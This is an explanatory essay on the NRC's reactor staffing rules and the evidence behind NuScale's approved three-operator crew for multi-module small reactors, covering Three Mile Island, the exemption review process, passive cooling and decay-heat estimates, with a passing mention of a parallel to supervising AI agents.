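# Fewer operators for small modular reactors and microreactors: the evidence regulators accepted, and whether it applies to AI

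## Why nuclear plants have a minimum crew

Every nuclear power plant in the United States must keep a set number of licensed people on shift at all hours, including the many hours when they have little to do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, set this number in 10 CFR 50.54(m), a regulation it adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The number rises with the number of reactors at the site, regardless of their size.

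For decades that rule was a workable shortcut, because US power reactors were large and ran in much the same way. It fits two newer kinds of plant badly. A small modular reactor plant gets its output from several small, self-contained reactors, or modules, and one developer, NuScale Power of Oregon, wants to run twelve of them from a single control room. A microreactor is smaller, producing about 20 megawatts of electricity or less, and usually comes from a factory by truck or rail. (Some authors set the limit at 20 megawatts of heat, which would make only about a third as much electricity.) Developers of both want fewer operators per reactor than the rule allows, and some microreactor developers want none on site. The same issue arises when a few people are to supervise many automated systems, including AI agents.

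### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, some of which split more atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them slows the reaction and withdrawing them speeds it up. Water or another coolant carries the heat away from the fuel, and in most plants that heat makes steam for a turbine.

A trip is a rapid shutdown in which the control rods go into the core and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. Automatic protection systems can trip a reactor, and operators can also trip it by hand.

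A reactor keeps producing heat after a trip because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power and then declines. In a large plant, it is enough to melt the fuel within hours if nothing carries it away. Most of the danger after a trip, and most of what the crew has to worry about, comes from this heat.

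The NRC issues two grades of operator licence. A reactor operator works the controls. A senior reactor operator may also work them, and directs the other operators. With a few exceptions, such as trainees, nobody else may operate the controls. Under 10 CFR 55.45, candidates must show an examiner that they can carry out pre-startup procedures and work the console. In normal running the crew mostly watches the plant, but it also starts the reactor up, changes its power, tests equipment, answers alarms and keeps the plant within the limits in its licence. After a trip, the same people check that the rods went in and that cooling has started, work out what failed, follow the emergency procedures, and start by hand any equipment that should have started automatically but didn't.

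### When the safety analysis counts on a person

An applicant for a reactor licence has to analyse how the plant would respond to accidents and upsets. Some of these, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power, are design-basis events, which the plant must be designed to withstand. Beyond-design-basis events are rarer and usually involve several failures at once, such as losing outside power and then every backup generator. Engineers analyse these too, but the design does not have to withstand them.

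Some of these analyses rely on operators. For example, calculations may show that the fuel stays cool after a pipe break only if an operator opens a valve within thirty minutes. Opening the valve is then a credited action, and the safety case depends on the operator as much as it would on a pump. Under the NRC rule 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's described procedures include "assumed operator actions and response times". An owner needs a licence amendment to change these procedures if the change would raise the frequency or consequences of an accident more than minimally.

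Passive safety is the main way to get people out of that position. A passively safe reactor shuts down and cools itself by gravity, natural circulation and similar effects, with no pumps, outside power or operators. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (2005), which its reviewers use when an owner asks for a smaller crew, links passive safety to staffing through the time operators have to act. If natural forces keep the plant safe for longer, each shift could have fewer people because there would be time to call in more. Taken alone, this argument supports a smaller crew with others on call, but not an empty control room.

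### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a fault stopped the pumps that feed water to the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room showed the valve closed, so the crew did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

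The crew also could not see how much water was left. No instrument measured the level in the vessel that holds the core, because the vessel is normally always full. The crew judged it from the level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, which was high. Their training had stressed never letting the pressurizer fill completely, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a series by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows reactor safety. So they drained water out of the system faster and turned off a pump that had started automatically to add water. By the group's figures, about 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through the drain line, while 50 were coming in. The crew also stopped the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate in the low pressure. The water level fell, and the core overheated and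 partly melted. The release outside the plant was small. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

The reactor trip worked, and so did the emergency water supply at first. Decay heat did the damage after trained operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the water. This could mean that a plant needs better crews with better advice, or that it should not depend on its crew. The NRC acted on the first conclusion in its staffing rules, and it also tightened its requirements for equipment and automatic shutdown. Designers of small reactors base their case on the second conclusion.

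Studies of the Three Mile Island accident found that crews needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing trouble. One of the NRC's quick measures was to put an engineer on every shift, according to its staff's safety evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with its staffing plan. By 1 January 1980 every plant had to have a shift technical advisor on duty, with a bachelor's degree in engineering or the equivalent and specific training in how the plant behaves in an accident. The advisor counsels the shift supervisor and does not work the controls. The NRC meant the post to be temporary, until operator training and qualifications improved. In 1985 the Commission let plants give the job to one of the senior operators, and said it preferred this arrangement. In 1989 it still called the advisor "a worthwhile addition to the operating staff" and supported keeping the position. One of the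 disputes in NuScale's case was whether a crew of three can do without a separate engineer.

### The rule and how it counts

The staffing table came next. Before the accident, as the NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2024) recounts, the regulations asked only for one operator at the controls during operation and a senior operator at the site or on call. In July 1983 the NRC published a rule with fixed numbers, and plants had until 1 January 1984 to comply. With every reactor at the site running, the minimum crew on each shift is:

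| Reactors at the site | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The required number of operators falls when some reactors are shut down, but never to zero. A site whose only reactor is shut down still needs one senior operator and one operator, which makes sense because the fuel keeps producing decay heat.

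The NRC explained in its 2005 guidance that the table is based on no more than three reactors at a site, no more than two to a control room, and, as a margin of safety, enough people to run the plant "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them". The table has no row for three or more reactors in one control room.

A separate clause, 50.54(m)(2)(iii), is harder for a plant with many modules to meet. While a reactor is operating, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times. A licensed person must also be at the controls for each fuelled reactor, including one that has tripped and is only giving off decay heat. The NRC staff calculated that this would require up to twelve licensed operators at a NuScale plant. The senior operator would bring the total to as many as thirteen.

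A footnote to the table allows a smaller crew of two senior operators and four operators when the operating reactors share a control room. In the NRC's 2005 copy of the table, the footnote is attached only to the case of a site with three reactors and two control rooms where two of the reactors are running. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's independent panel of technical advisers, read it more broadly in its letter *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), where it wrote that the footnote "would suggest" the same crew for a three-reactor plant run from one room. That extrapolation is reasonable but tentative. For comparison, NuScale first proposed the same number of people, six, for twelve small reactors, before it cut the crew to three.

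The NRC has reported even short staffing lapses to the industry. *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a supervisor who left a control room for about 40 seconds while the plant was in hot shutdown. It also describes a 1993 incident in which the Byron plant in Illinois had less than its minimum crew for about 22 minutes while one reactor was at full power.

The NRC staff wrote in the 2024 draft that the crew numbers are based on how large water-cooled plants operate and "could require too many or too few operators" at other kinds of reactor. An owner can ask for an exemption, which is permission to depart from a rule, by showing that safety does not suffer. Since 2026, an applicant has also been able to use a newer set of rules, Part 53, under which it proposes its own numbers and supports them with human factors analysis (eCFR).

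### What the crew costs

A staffing rule based on the number of reactors is a much greater burden on a small reactor than on a large one. A single-reactor plant needs four licensed people per shift. Under the NRC's review plan for large plants, a plant should also have enough licensed staff for five shift rotations, which means about twenty people. That is one licensed person for every 50 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt reactor and two for every megawatt at a 10-megawatt microreactor.

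To be economical, a microreactor should ideally have fewer than 1.5 staff per megawatt of electricity, including maintenance and security people, according to *Assessment of Technoeconomic Opportunities in Automation for Nuclear Microreactors* (Naranjo De Candido, Buongiorno and colleagues, 2024). At 10 megawatts, that means fewer than 15 people, and the licensed crew alone would exceed that limit. A conventional US plant can afford to employ 500 to 1,000 people because it has so much electricity to sell.

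Abou Jaoude (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, estimates that staff account for the entire annual operating cost of MARVEL, a small test reactor, at about $3.9 million. A reactor making 1 megawatt of electricity around the clock produces 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, so a payroll of that size would come to about $447 per megawatt-hour. At 20 megawatts, it would come to about $22. A commercial reactor would have a different payroll. For comparison, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) projected a total cost of around $120 per megawatt-hour for a mature microreactor of about 20 megawatts. A reactor near the bottom of the size range could not employ a crew that expensive and produce electricity at anything close to that cost.

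Naranjo De Candido and colleagues estimate that automating the work and watching many reactors from one centre could cut on-site operating and maintenance costs by more than 80 percent. Their model leaves out repairs and off-site engineering staff. They also say they did not investigate whether one person could effectively monitor as many reactors as the model assigns, though the savings depend on this. Sarmiento and Radaideh, in *Break-Even Economics of Nuclear Microreactor Fleets in Southeast Michigan*, call microreactor economics "commercially unproven", since nobody yet operates a fleet.

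A smaller crew would be a worthwhile saving for NuScale, but the plant's viability doesn't depend on it as a microreactor's might. In *NuScale targets SMR staff costs below nuclear industry average*, a Nuclear Energy Insider interview that seems to date from 2018, a NuScale engineer put the staff at about 0.7 per megawatt for a 600-megawatt plant, or around 420 people. The six-person crew that the company was then proposing would account for 30 of them over five rotations. Going from the thirteen posts required by a strict reading of the rule to three would save about 50 jobs.

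In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to work out how to license and regulate microreactors in eight areas. The NRC's *Regulatory Activities* page lists staffing and operations first.

The developers' commercial motive is a reason to examine their case closely, but it doesn't count against it. Fewer people are enough only if three conditions hold. First, the reactors must reach a safe state, and stay in it, without needing help that a small crew could not give in time. Second, two or three people must be able to follow the remaining work, even when several modules go wrong together. The old table never had to cover that situation because it never put more than two reactors in one control room. Third, something must catch a case like Three Mile Island, in which the instruments give misleading readings and the crew is confident and wrong. Headcount is a poor measure of this third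 condition, since the control room at Three Mile Island was staffed.

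## What an applicant must show to run with fewer operators

10 CFR 50.12 sets the legal test for an exemption from the staffing rule. The exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. The applicant must also point to special circumstances, for example that its plant would achieve the rule's purpose without fully complying with it.

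That test doesn't mention crews. The NRC added the detail in its 2005 guidance on exemption requests, NUREG-1791, where it tells its reviewers to check that safety would stay at a level "comparable" to compliance with the staffing rule. The last of the eleven review steps is stricter, because "comparable" leaves room for slightly less safety. In that step, the reviewer must decide whether the exemption gives "at least the same level of assurance" as the current regulations. NRC guidance does not bind applicants, so an applicant could make its case some other way, but it would still have to persuade reviewers who work from these checklists.

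### Why the NRC went case by case

In papers from 1993 and 2002, NRC staff questioned whether a crew should control more than two reactors from one room, or work with fewer people than the rule requires. They thought the right crew size might depend on the design, and they planned to judge smaller crews by analysing the crew's work in normal operation and in accidents.

The main experiment available came from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) reports the results. Reactor vendors expected operators at passively safe plants to do different work from today's crews, which put the US rule's minimum crew size in doubt, according to *Interim results of the study of control room crew staffing for advanced passive reactor plants*. The researchers simulated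 a conventional plant, Loviisa in Finland, and a version of Loviisa with passive safety features. They ran each plant with a normal crew, sized to the US rule, and with a smaller "minimum" crew, according to the summary in *Effects of advanced plant design features and control room staffing on operator and plant performance*. The normal crew had four people. The researchers measured how well the operators and the plant performed.

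Hallbert and colleagues concluded that staffing decisions should be based on design features, such as the degree of automation and the behaviour of passive systems, and that determining the crew a plant needs requires tests of operator and crew performance. These conclusions support a method for setting crew size, but they don't provide a number that a regulator could copy into a rule. In the experiment, the researchers changed the layout of the control room along with the safety systems, so a difference between the two plants could come from either. Each crew also looked after only one reactor, so the experiment doesn't show how a crew copes with several.

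The NRC then hired contractors to turn the idea into a review process. They reviewed research on staffing and human performance, interviewed NRC staff and reactor vendors, and held a workshop with outside experts in March 2003. Their 2004 report, *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, lists assumptions in the rule that might not hold for new designs, including that the controls are in a permanent control room on site. The NRC staff chose to handle such designs through exemptions. Nobody yet knew what applicants would ask for, so the contractors aimed for a process that could cover a wide range of requests.

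The staff kept to this approach for plants with many modules. In SECY-11-0098 (2011), a paper on operator staffing at small and multi-module plants, they told the Commission that they would handle such plants by exemption in the near term and look to change the regulations later. The paper did not set a crew size. Waiting made sense because a fixed number needs to be based on finished designs and operating experience, and small modular reactors in the United States had neither. Waiting also meant that each applicant had to make its own case. When NuScale proposed a crew of six, the NRC staff noted that this did not comply with the rule and turned to NUREG-1791. The general rule, Part 53, came only in 2026.

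### From the request to the staffing plan

An applicant starts by naming the exact clauses it wants to depart from and defining any term whose meaning changes. For example, if one person watches four modules on one set of screens, the applicant has to explain what "at the controls" means for each module. If the request also needs an exemption from a rule the applicant overlooked, the reviewer stops until the applicant corrects the omission.

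The applicant must next describe its concept of operations, meaning who runs the plant and how. This covers the number of people on each shift, what each of them does, which jobs are automated, and when a person may override the automation. For a plant with several modules, it also covers how the crew will run them together, and how it will run some while builders are still adding others. A vague description weakens the rest of the applicant's case. In the experiment behind *Staffing in small modular reactors*, licensed operators ran a simulator of a six-reactor plant without a defined concept of operations, and they varied in how they organised themselves and shared responsibility. Two crews of the same size may therefore be doing quite different jobs, so a good result from one is weak evidence about the other.

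The applicant then chooses the operational conditions to analyse, concentrating on those that are hardest for people. Under NUREG-1791 the list should cover startup, shutdown and refuelling, failures of instruments and displays, accidents, and significant beyond-design-basis events from the plant's risk analysis. It should also include tiring conditions such as fatigue, night work and swings between quiet and busy periods. The applicant must justify any omission. This is probably the step where a weak case can most easily look strong. A list that assumed working instruments, for example, would have left out the accident at Three Mile Island. A crew of three might do well in every scenario where one module fails and the instruments are correct, but the reviewer could not learn from this how the crew would do on a night when two modules fail and one display is wrong.

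A new design will have little operating experience of its own, so the applicant reviews experience at similar plants and in other fields, such as chemical manufacturing and the military. The applicant also divides the plant's safety functions among people, automatic systems and passive features, and reviewers check that the functions given to people suit human abilities. A design team that automates whatever is easy to automate and leaves the rest to the operators could fail this check, because the remaining tasks may not make up a job that anyone can do well.

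In the task analysis, the applicant breaks the operators' share into individual tasks. For each one it has to state:

- the alarm or reading that tells the operator to start
- the information and decisions the task involves, and who else must agree
- the time available before the plant reaches a limit, and the time the operator needs
- the load on the operator's eyes, ears, hands and thinking
- whether the operator can do other tasks at the same time

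The NRC wants a statistical distribution for the time an operator needs, or at least a typical minimum and maximum, because people vary. A single average time per task would hide the slow cases, which matter most for safety. Applicants also have to consider reduced staffing and hazards that could put an operator out of action, so they must now analyse the margin that the old table provided with "one more" person. Losing one person is serious for a crew of three because it removes a third of the crew.

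Job definitions group the tasks into posts. Reviewers look for duties that conflict. The NRC's example is the senior operator, who is supposed to keep track of the whole plant but in the past also had to take control actions or answer requests from outside the control room, and could lose the overview as a result. Cutting a crew tends to make such conflicts worse, since the same duties fall on fewer people.

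The applicant produces the staffing plan only after this work. The plan gives the number of people in each post, the shift schedules and the time it takes extra staff to arrive. A plan that relies on someone driving in from home fails if the plant needs that person within twenty minutes and the drive takes forty.

### Testing the crew

The NRC calls staffing plan validation the most important step of the review. The applicant has to show that the proposed crew can do its work as events unfold and the plant responds to the crew's actions. The evidence can come from operating experience, from people working in a simulator, or from computer models of human performance. Operating experience may not exist, though. Simulators are often busy with training, and few people may be qualified to run a plant that nobody has built. Models can cover many more situations and crew sizes, but they often depend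 on estimated task times and error rates.

The applicant must show that the crew can complete its tasks within set criteria. The applicant proposes these criteria for its own plant, and the reviewer judges whether they are reasonable. NUREG-1791 gives examples such as no omitted actions, no more than 60 seconds between an event and the start of a given task, and task times no more than 10 percent over nominal. The applicant must also show that the crew's workload is neither too high nor too low, and that the operators maintain situation awareness, meaning they correctly understand what has happened, what is happening and what will happen next.

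Suppose, to take a made-up example, that one operator at a plant with several modules is dealing with a failed pump on Module 4. An alarm then comes in from Module 9, whose automatic trip has not acted, and the operator has to trip it by hand. Assume that the safety analysis gives 10 minutes before Module 9 reaches a limit. A task analysis might give these times, in minutes:

| Step | Fast | Slow |
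|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm from Module 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Leave Module 4 in a stable condition | 0.5 | 3 |
| Check that the alarm is real and comes from Module 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Tell the supervisor and get agreement | 0.25 | 1 |
| Trip Module 9 and confirm that the rods are in | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 2.75 | 8.5 |

Whether the crew passes depends on the criterion the applicant proposes. Even if every step is slow, the operator finishes with a minute and a half to spare, so the crew meets a criterion of finishing in time. It would fail a criterion of starting within 60 seconds of the alarm, because noticing the alarm and disengaging from Module 4 takes 1 to 4.5 minutes.

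If a third module is added, and the operator first has to spend 2 to 4 minutes on its alarm, the total becomes 4.75 to 12.5 minutes. If each time is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and the steps are independent, the operator misses the 10-minute limit about one time in ten. The real miss rate could well be higher, since a tired operator or a confusing display would slow several steps at once. The average total is only about 8.6 minutes, so the average alone would not reveal the problem.

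The applicant could fix this by putting a second operator on Module 4, which saves up to 3 minutes, or by automating a backup trip. It could also change the design so that Module 9 stays safe for hours without a trip, or needs no operator action at all. That last option makes the staffing case much easier, but the engineers would then have to prove that the module will behave that way.

### Measuring workload

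Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff use to review licence applications, covers human factors. The revised chapter (NRC, 2016) asks applicants for operating licences to address all twelve elements of the NRC's model for reviewing human factors programmes, including staffing and task analysis. An attachment gives reviewers a way to assess workload when an applicant proposes a low minimum crew. The reviewer picks the operating conditions most likely to overload the crew, works out who does which tasks and when the tasks overlap, and estimates the resulting workload. The NRC can then compare its own view of where the crew is likely to struggle with the scenarios the applicant chose to test, which helps it notice if the applicant left out hard ones.

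Most measures of workload rely on operators' own ratings. The best known is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental effort, time pressure and frustration, among other things. Such ratings can show that a crew feels overloaded, but they're a poor guide to whether it understands the plant, because a crew that has misread a situation may feel comfortable. To measure situation awareness, a researcher can stop the simulator, blank the displays, ask the operators about the state of the plant and compare their answers with the simulator's values. The NRC's technical basis, written by contractors, reviews methods for measuring both. Questions about the state of the plant are much closer to what a reviewer would want to know after Three Mile Island, where the crew was wrongly confident that it had too much water.

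### Comparable with what?

Showing "comparable" safety requires knowing how safe a plant is when it complies with the rule. Nobody measured this when the NRC wrote the staffing table. The numbers came from practice at large plants, and the table doesn't show how much safety the fourth operator adds. The comparison is even harder for twelve modules run from one control room, which the table never covered. It's far from obvious that the thirteen people required by a strict reading of the rule would run such a plant more safely than six would.

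An applicant could avoid some of these problems by running the same scenarios with both the crew size the rule requires and the smaller crew, as the Halden researchers did. The validation criteria in NUREG-1791 don't require this comparison. Reviewers check the smaller crew against fixed limits on time, errors, workload and situation awareness. So in practice an applicant shows that its crew meets those limits in the conditions it tested, and the reviewer infers that safety is comparable to that with the larger crew.

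This approach has a good defence, because an exemption at least requires someone to test the crew against the plant it will run, whereas the staffing table applies to every plant whether or not its crew could handle an emergency. If the table requires too many people at some designs and too few at others, as the NRC staff now accept, matching it exactly would be a poor goal.

The NRC's *Issue 175* also reports that in an earlier study of shift staffing, every plant surveyed typically had more people on shift than its licence required, although the owners were looking for ways to cut costs. Plants with reactors from similar vendors also made very different decisions when their crews walked through the same scenarios. Because plants typically ran with more people than required, their good safety record is partly the result of crews larger than the legal minimum. An applicant who shows that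 three people are as safe as the minimum crew has not shown that they are as safe as those larger crews.

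## Reactors that shut down and cool without operator action

The operator in the made-up example had ten minutes to trip Module 9. NuScale's case for a small crew starts from the claim that its modules have no such deadline. In the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand, a module shuts down and cools itself, and the fuel stays safe for at least three days even if nobody touches the controls. If this is right, the plant needs far fewer operators in the first hour of an accident.

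NuScale has designed two versions of its plant. The US600 has up to twelve modules of 50 megawatts of electricity each, and NuScale tested its crews on a simulator of that version. The US460 has up to six modules of 77 megawatts each. The NRC approved the US460 in May 2025, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order* (2025).

### How a module cools itself

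A module is a steel reactor vessel that holds the core, two steam generators and a pressurizer. A second steel vessel, the containment, surrounds it and stands partly under water in a pool below ground level. During normal operation there is a vacuum between the two vessels. Water circulates through the core without pumps. It heats up in the core, rises through a central channel, gives up heat to the steam generator tubes, becomes denser and sinks back down outside the channel.

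The NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*, the opening chapter of its 2025 evaluation of the US460, covers the systems that act after a fault:

1. Automatic protection equipment trips the reactor, and all 16 control rod assemblies go into the core.
2. Valves close on pipes that pass through the containment wall, which keeps the cooling water inside.
3. If the normal feedwater has stopped, each steam generator becomes part of a closed loop. Decay heat boils the water in its tubes, and the steam flows to a condenser in the pool, turns back into water and drains down again. Each module has two of these loops, and either one can carry away all the decay heat.
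4. If a pipe has broken, valves at the top of the reactor vessel open and let steam out into the containment. The steam condenses on the steel wall, which the pool cools from outside. The water collects at the bottom and flows back to the core through valves in the side of the reactor vessel. These valves sit high enough that the water level stays above the fuel.

Gravity, boiling and condensation drive the cooling, but some valves still have to change position. NuScale (2014) describes them as fail-safe, meaning they start the cooling when they lose power. In the US460, for example, direct-current power holds the emergency vent valves shut. If two channels of that power fail, the reactor trips, the containment isolates and both cooling systems start, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*. A blackout should therefore start the cooling at a NuScale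 plant, whereas at an older plant it stops the cooling pumps unless backup generators start.

The design also addresses part of what went wrong at Three Mile Island, where water left the reactor's cooling system through a stuck valve and did not return. If a safety valve on a NuScale reactor vessel stuck open, the steam would go into the containment, and the emergency system could return the water to the core. Water could still escape permanently through a broken pipe outside the containment or a failed steam generator tube, so the isolation valves have to close in those cases. NuScale includes both kinds of failure in its risk analysis.

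### How much heat is left

The Way–Wigner formula, named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives a quick estimate of decay heat:

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} = 0.0622\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here P₀ is the reactor's power before the trip, t is the number of seconds since the trip, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a reactor that had run for two years, the first term in the brackets is 0.194 one hour after the trip, and the second is 0.028. Their difference, multiplied by 0.0622, is about 1.04 percent of the earlier power. After one day the figure is about 0.47 percent.

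The table applies those percentages to three reactors. The large one makes about 1,000 megawatts of electricity and the microreactor about 3.

| | Large reactor | US460 module | Microreactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat at full power | 3,000 MW | 250 MW | 10 MW |
| Heat one hour after a trip | 31 MW | 2.6 MW | 0.10 MW |
| Heat one day after a trip | 14 MW | 1.2 MW | 0.05 MW |
| Water this heat could boil off, at one hour | 830 litres a minute | 69 litres a minute | 3 litres a minute |

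Licensing calculations use more detailed methods, but the formula is good enough for comparing reactor sizes. The percentages are the same for all three reactors, so a small core gives off as much heat relative to its power as a large one. But its total heat is small enough to escape through the vessel walls without pumps. After a day, the microreactor gives off about as much heat as 20 electric kettles.

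An hour after a large reactor shuts down, removing its heat by boiling takes about 14 litres of water a second, which people or equipment must keep supplying. A NuScale module needs a little over 1 litre a second, and that water is already in the pool where the module sits.

### What the 72-hour claim covers

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the crew of three in 2021 partly because operators need not intervene within 72 hours in any of the defined design-basis events. This reason does not cover beyond-design-basis events, and, according to the NRC, the accident analysis for the US600 started from internal events in a single module at power.

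The pool is part of the reason for the time limit. In a design-basis accident with a long loss of outside and backup power, the pool warms up and eventually boils. The NRC found that it holds enough water to cool the US460's modules for at least 72 hours without anyone adding more. NuScale claims that a module can cool itself indefinitely without added water. That may well be true, since the module gives off less and less heat and the water boils off more slowly, but the case for fewer operators doesn't depend on it.

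Three days is long enough for an owner to bring in several full shifts and a team of engineers before anyone has to add water. NuScale's plan still keeps a senior operator in the control room and a licensed person at the controls whenever any module contains fuel.

### Two actions left for the crew

For events beyond the design basis, NuScale's risk analysis for the US600 found two important human actions, meaning operator actions that affect the plant's risk enough to need special attention. Operators would have to take them only in certain events involving multiple failures of the plant's safety systems.

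NuScale's staffing conditions did not name the two actions, and the NRC staff asked about this. The company replied that the actions' identity was "irrelevant to the staffing plan". It said the features that mattered, in order of importance, were that one licensed operator could do the actions, that the operator could do them from the control room, and that they were few and had obvious cues. NuScale argued that adding operators would not make success more likely as long as a design kept those features.

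The staff agreed, mainly because they had watched crews in three rounds of simulator testing. They saw that the cue was recognisable and that one person could complete the actions from the control room. They also noted that the analysed beyond-design-basis events required no immediate operator action.

The staff pointed out that the plan lets one of the three operators be anywhere on the site, but in the latest test all three were in the control room from the start. NuScale answered that the two who must be there could begin stabilising the affected modules and leave notifications and other emergency paperwork until the third returned. The staff concluded that one operator and one senior operator could comfortably carry out the two actions.

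This is good evidence about carrying out the actions, but weaker evidence that a fourth person would add nothing, because a fourth person might notice that the others had misread the situation. The finding also concerns one operator doing the actions when a module needs them. If the same safety systems failed on several modules, someone would have to repeat them on each, and the time available would matter much more.

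### The conditions on the approval

The NRC staff did not approve a crew of three for any plant that NuScale might design. Their 2021 safety evaluation lets an applicant rely on the staffing plan only if its plant meets these conditions:

- The safety analysis credits no operator actions in design-basis events.
- There are two important human actions, which are easy to recognise and which a single licensed operator can complete from the control room.
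- The control room keeps certain features, including displays of critical safety functions, alarms that link to the right procedure, and trend monitoring for every module.
- Operators' training covers listed subjects, such as accident analysis and how to limit core damage.

An applicant must also check any change to NuScale's assumptions about the crew's other work. For example, NuScale assumed that the crew doesn't direct refuelling or serve on the fire brigade, and that a separate unlicensed person handles calls to outside agencies in an emergency.

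The staff relied mainly on the first two conditions to account for a possible increase in reactor power. When they audited the crew tests in August 2020, NuScale was planning 60-megawatt modules, but its simulator modelled 50-megawatt ones. The staff thought the extra power might change the accident analysis and create new actions that operators had to take. If the higher-power plant still needed no credited actions and had only a couple of simple important ones, the simulator evidence would still apply. Otherwise, the applicant would have to show that the extra work didn't require another operator.

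These conditions were a sensible way to approve a crew before the final design existed, because they track the plant feature that makes a small crew plausible. A limit on megawatts would have been simpler but less relevant. However, none of the conditions sets a minimum time for the important actions. NuScale reported large time margins, and the staff relied on long times, but a design that cut the time an operator has to act from hours to minutes could still meet the second condition as written. Going from 50 to 77 megawatts raises a module's decay heat by roughly half, which shortens the time needed to boil away a given amount of water by about a third.

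### What the review of the US460 concluded

NuScale raised the planned output of each module from 60 megawatts at the time of the August 2020 audit to 77, and cut the maximum number of modules from twelve to six. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a review chapter based on the October 2023 version of the application, accepts the earlier tests and analyses as a technical basis for three licensed operators to run up to six US460 modules, subject to the 2021 conditions. The staff reasoned that six modules would be less work than the twelve on which NuScale had tested the crew.

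The two important human actions were also no longer classed as important, because NuScale's design changes had altered their effect on risk and they no longer crossed the threshold. The uprate therefore passed the test that the staff had set for it. In the same chapter, the staff say that operators still need to take a "few actions" in beyond-design-basis events, though not until a relatively long time after the event begins.

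Six modules may also leave a crew with too little to do. The staff recognised that underloaded operators can drift into administrative work and be slow to notice a change in the plant. They accepted the risk because one operator's main job is to monitor the plant, alarms signal changes, and no design-basis event needs a quick response. The last reason is the strongest because, unlike the first two, it doesn't depend on an attentive operator or working alarms.

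NuScale's plant has more operators per megawatt than a large reactor. Three operators run 462 megawatts, or 154 each, while four operators running a 1,000-megawatt reactor cover 250 each. NuScale's exemption mostly removes the requirement for extra operators that comes from splitting a plant into small units.

Even with the approval, any company that wants to build a US460 must still ask for the staffing exemption, and the final control room must pass a full test with operators before the plant can run. Power Magazine notes that the NRC can reopen matters settled in a standard design approval, which is less final than a design certification. The Idaho project that the US460 was first meant for collapsed in November 2023, when the towns' utilities withdrew over rising costs, so the NRC had no operating plant on which to check any of this.

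### Trouble in several modules at once

Two or three people can easily look after one module that is cooling itself. An event that affects every module, such as an earthquake, a flood or a fire, is harder for a small crew. NuScale accepts that a fire inside the plant could require more than one module to shut down, and that flooding in several areas could trip more than one. It argues that this adds no danger because each module's cooling is fail-safe and doesn't depend on the others, so damage in one module would not make damage in another more likely. NuScale made a similar argument about earthquakes in material it sent to the NRC, saying that the plant does not rely on electrical power, added water or operators.

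The reply works well for a loss of power, the main problem at many older plants, but less well for a hidden fault that all the modules share, such as a bad batch of valves. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six modules has a 1 in 10,000 chance that its passive cooling fails after a trip. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more modules fail in the same event is about 1.5 in 10 million. If 5 percent of failures come from a cause common to all six modules, the chance that all six fail together is 5 in a million, more than thirty times higher. The case for fewer operators depends on this joint risk being small, and a good safety record for a single module would not show that it is.

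NuScale did its full risk analysis for a single module and then used it to draw conclusions about six. The analysis covers the effect of one module on its neighbours in the pool. The NRC describes NuScale's treatment of external events that hit several modules as qualitative, meaning NuScale reasoned about the risk without putting a number on it. The crew tests offer some separate reassurance, because one simulated event affected every module and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

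The pool is a more obvious shared weakness, because it is the only safety-related system that the US460's modules have in common. The NRC says that it can handle a design-basis event in one module while the others go through a controlled shutdown. A rough calculation with the Way–Wigner formula supports this. Six modules that all tripped from full power would release about 1.8 million megajoules of decay heat over 72 hours. Even if the water started at boiling point, that would boil away about 800 tonnes, or a third of an Olympic swimming pool. Used fuel stored in the connected pool would add some more heat. The heat therefore looks manageable, and an accident that drained or damaged the pool would be a much greater worry.

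### What the risk analysis could miss

The list of important human actions comes from the risk analysis, so a gap in the analysis could leave out an action that the crew will need to take. NuScale had to do the analysis without a finished plant, a chosen site, operating procedures or details such as cable routes. It identified eleven kinds of internal event that could start an accident while the reactor is at power. NuScale assessed the work against the industry standard itself, without outside peer review.

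The NRC found this acceptable at the design stage. Its guidance doesn't require a peer review at that stage, and NuScale used conservative assumptions to cover what it didn't know. NuScale also tested the effect of changing some inputs. For example, it doubled the estimated frequency of one kind of pipe break inside the containment, and its conclusions about risk didn't change. If a new important action turns up in a later version of the analysis, NuScale has to evaluate it before the plant starts up.

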